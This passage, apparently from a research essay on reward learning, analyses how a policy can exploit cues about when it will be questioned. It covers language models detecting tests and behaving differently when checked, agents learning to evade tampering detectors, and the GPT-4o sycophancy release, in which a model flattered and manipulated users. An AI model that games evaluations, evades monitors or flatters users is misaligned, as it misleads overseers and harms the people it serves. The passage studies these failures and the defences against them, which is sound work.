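The fourth condition prevents the policy from deciding when the questioning ends, which a model that asks its own questions usually does. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained models to ask about details missing from a request. When the trained models could choose how many questions to ask, they asked an average of 0.45 to 4.78 fewer than a baseline that asked a fixed number, depending on the setting. The training also helped them recover more of the missing details, so they may just have become more efficient. Stopping early becomes a problem when it depends on whether the answers so far suit the policy, as it did for the child who stopped at the first "banker".

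Designers can fix the number of questions instead, but this can reveal when the next one is coming. In the earlier example, the selector asks the father once in ten days, and the child can spend 1 point on a favor that gains 9 points if the question comes that day. The favor isn't worth doing while every day looks equally likely. But if the child can tell whether the father has already answered, the chance of a question rises each day that none arrives. If none has come by the third day, eight possible days are left, and a favor gains $9/8 = 1.125$ points on average, which is more than the 1 point spent. If none has come by the tenth day, the child knows it will come that day.

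A separate draw each day avoids this. If the chance of a question stays at 1 in 10 until the father has answered, the child learns nothing by waiting, and a favor never gains more than 0.9 points. The drawback is a 35% chance that nobody asks the father within the ten days.

Even a weak cue can remove the protection. Suppose the father tidies his desk on 60% of the days when a question is coming and on 50% of other days. A tidy desk raises the chance of a question only from 10% to 11.8%, but that makes a favor worth 1.06 points, so the child does the favor.

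In general, let $p$ be the chance of a question on any given day, $C$ the cost of influencing the answer, and $G$ the gain if a question comes. If the cue appears with probability $h$ before a question and $f$ otherwise, acting on it pays when

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{C(1-p)}{p(G-C)}$$

With the numbers above, the cue has to be only 1.125 times as common before a question as at other times. If questions came on 1 day in 1,000, it would have to be 125 times as common. Rare questions are much harder to exploit, but they also give the learner less information.

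The same problem arises when people judge a policy's behavior, because a policy that knows when someone will check can limit its good behavior to those times. Language models can detect tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. All of them scored well above chance, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open models also distinguished test prompts from real ones, but the models rarely mentioned this in their replies. Designers therefore can't rely on a model to say when it has recognized a test.

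A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes the two and cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models showed a difference in compliance of more than 1%. However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model misbehaved more in some cases after being made less likely to voice suspicions of a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model's judgment when asked afterward doesn't show whether it recognized the test at the time.

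The strongest protection is to make the random draw after the policy has acted. If a system records all of the policy's work and then picks clips for people to judge, no cue about the choice can exist while the policy is working. The counterfactual oracle likewise commits to an answer before the draw decides whether anyone will read it.

This also works for the father. The selector can ask him every day, then pick one day's answer at random at the end and use only that one. The child can't tell which of the ten days will count, so a favor is worth 0.9 points again, but the selector needs ten answers to use one. Random selection still doesn't protect against a large enough gain or a favor whose effect lasts.

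### Designers who adjust the selector

Designers who dislike a policy's behavior may change the selector and train again. The policy's behavior can then influence the next set of questions through the designers. The first condition fails, even if each selector on its own was properly separated.

Suppose the designers compare "always ask the mother" with "always ask the father" in the BD world and keep the rule that leads to the higher score. A child scores 10 under the first rule and 1 under the second, so the designers keep the first, which the child would also have chosen because of its higher score.

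Random selection offers little protection if designers can repeat it and choose among the results. Suppose a coin picks the parent, and the designers run the whole process five times and keep the run with the highest score. The child then becomes a banker with probability $1 - (1/2)^5$, or 97%. This can happen unintentionally, because developers routinely train several versions and release the best one. Williams and colleagues evaluated the version with the highest reward to reflect this practice. In their experiments, the reward was the users' approval, which the model had learned to manipulate.

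A 2025 product release shows how users' approval can affect designers' decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers felt the new model was slightly off, but its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it, so the company released it on April 25. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because the model was flattering users, reinforcing their doubts and anger, and encouraging impulsive actions.

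Designers who judge a question selector by how much users like the resulting policy can make the same mistake, even though OpenAI was choosing a model and nothing suggests that the model was trying to win the trial. OpenAI has since said that it will hold back a release over testers' concerns even when the trial results look good.

Tests for manipulation can mislead designers in a similar way. Uesato and colleagues point out that when an agent learns during training to evade a tampering detector, its designers may think it has stopped tampering. Designers can instead keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to deploy the finished agent, but this becomes less reliable each time an agent fails and they train another. If each tampering agent has a 5% chance of passing, and the designers train up to 20 such agents until one passes, they have a 64% chance of deploying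 one.

Designers can still replace a bad selector without letting the policy influence the choice. They can decide in advance how many selectors to try, and compare them by how well the reward function learned with each one predicts separate answers from people who have had no contact with any of the policies. A selector that always asks the mother is then chosen only if her answers predict what those people say, however much reward banking earns.
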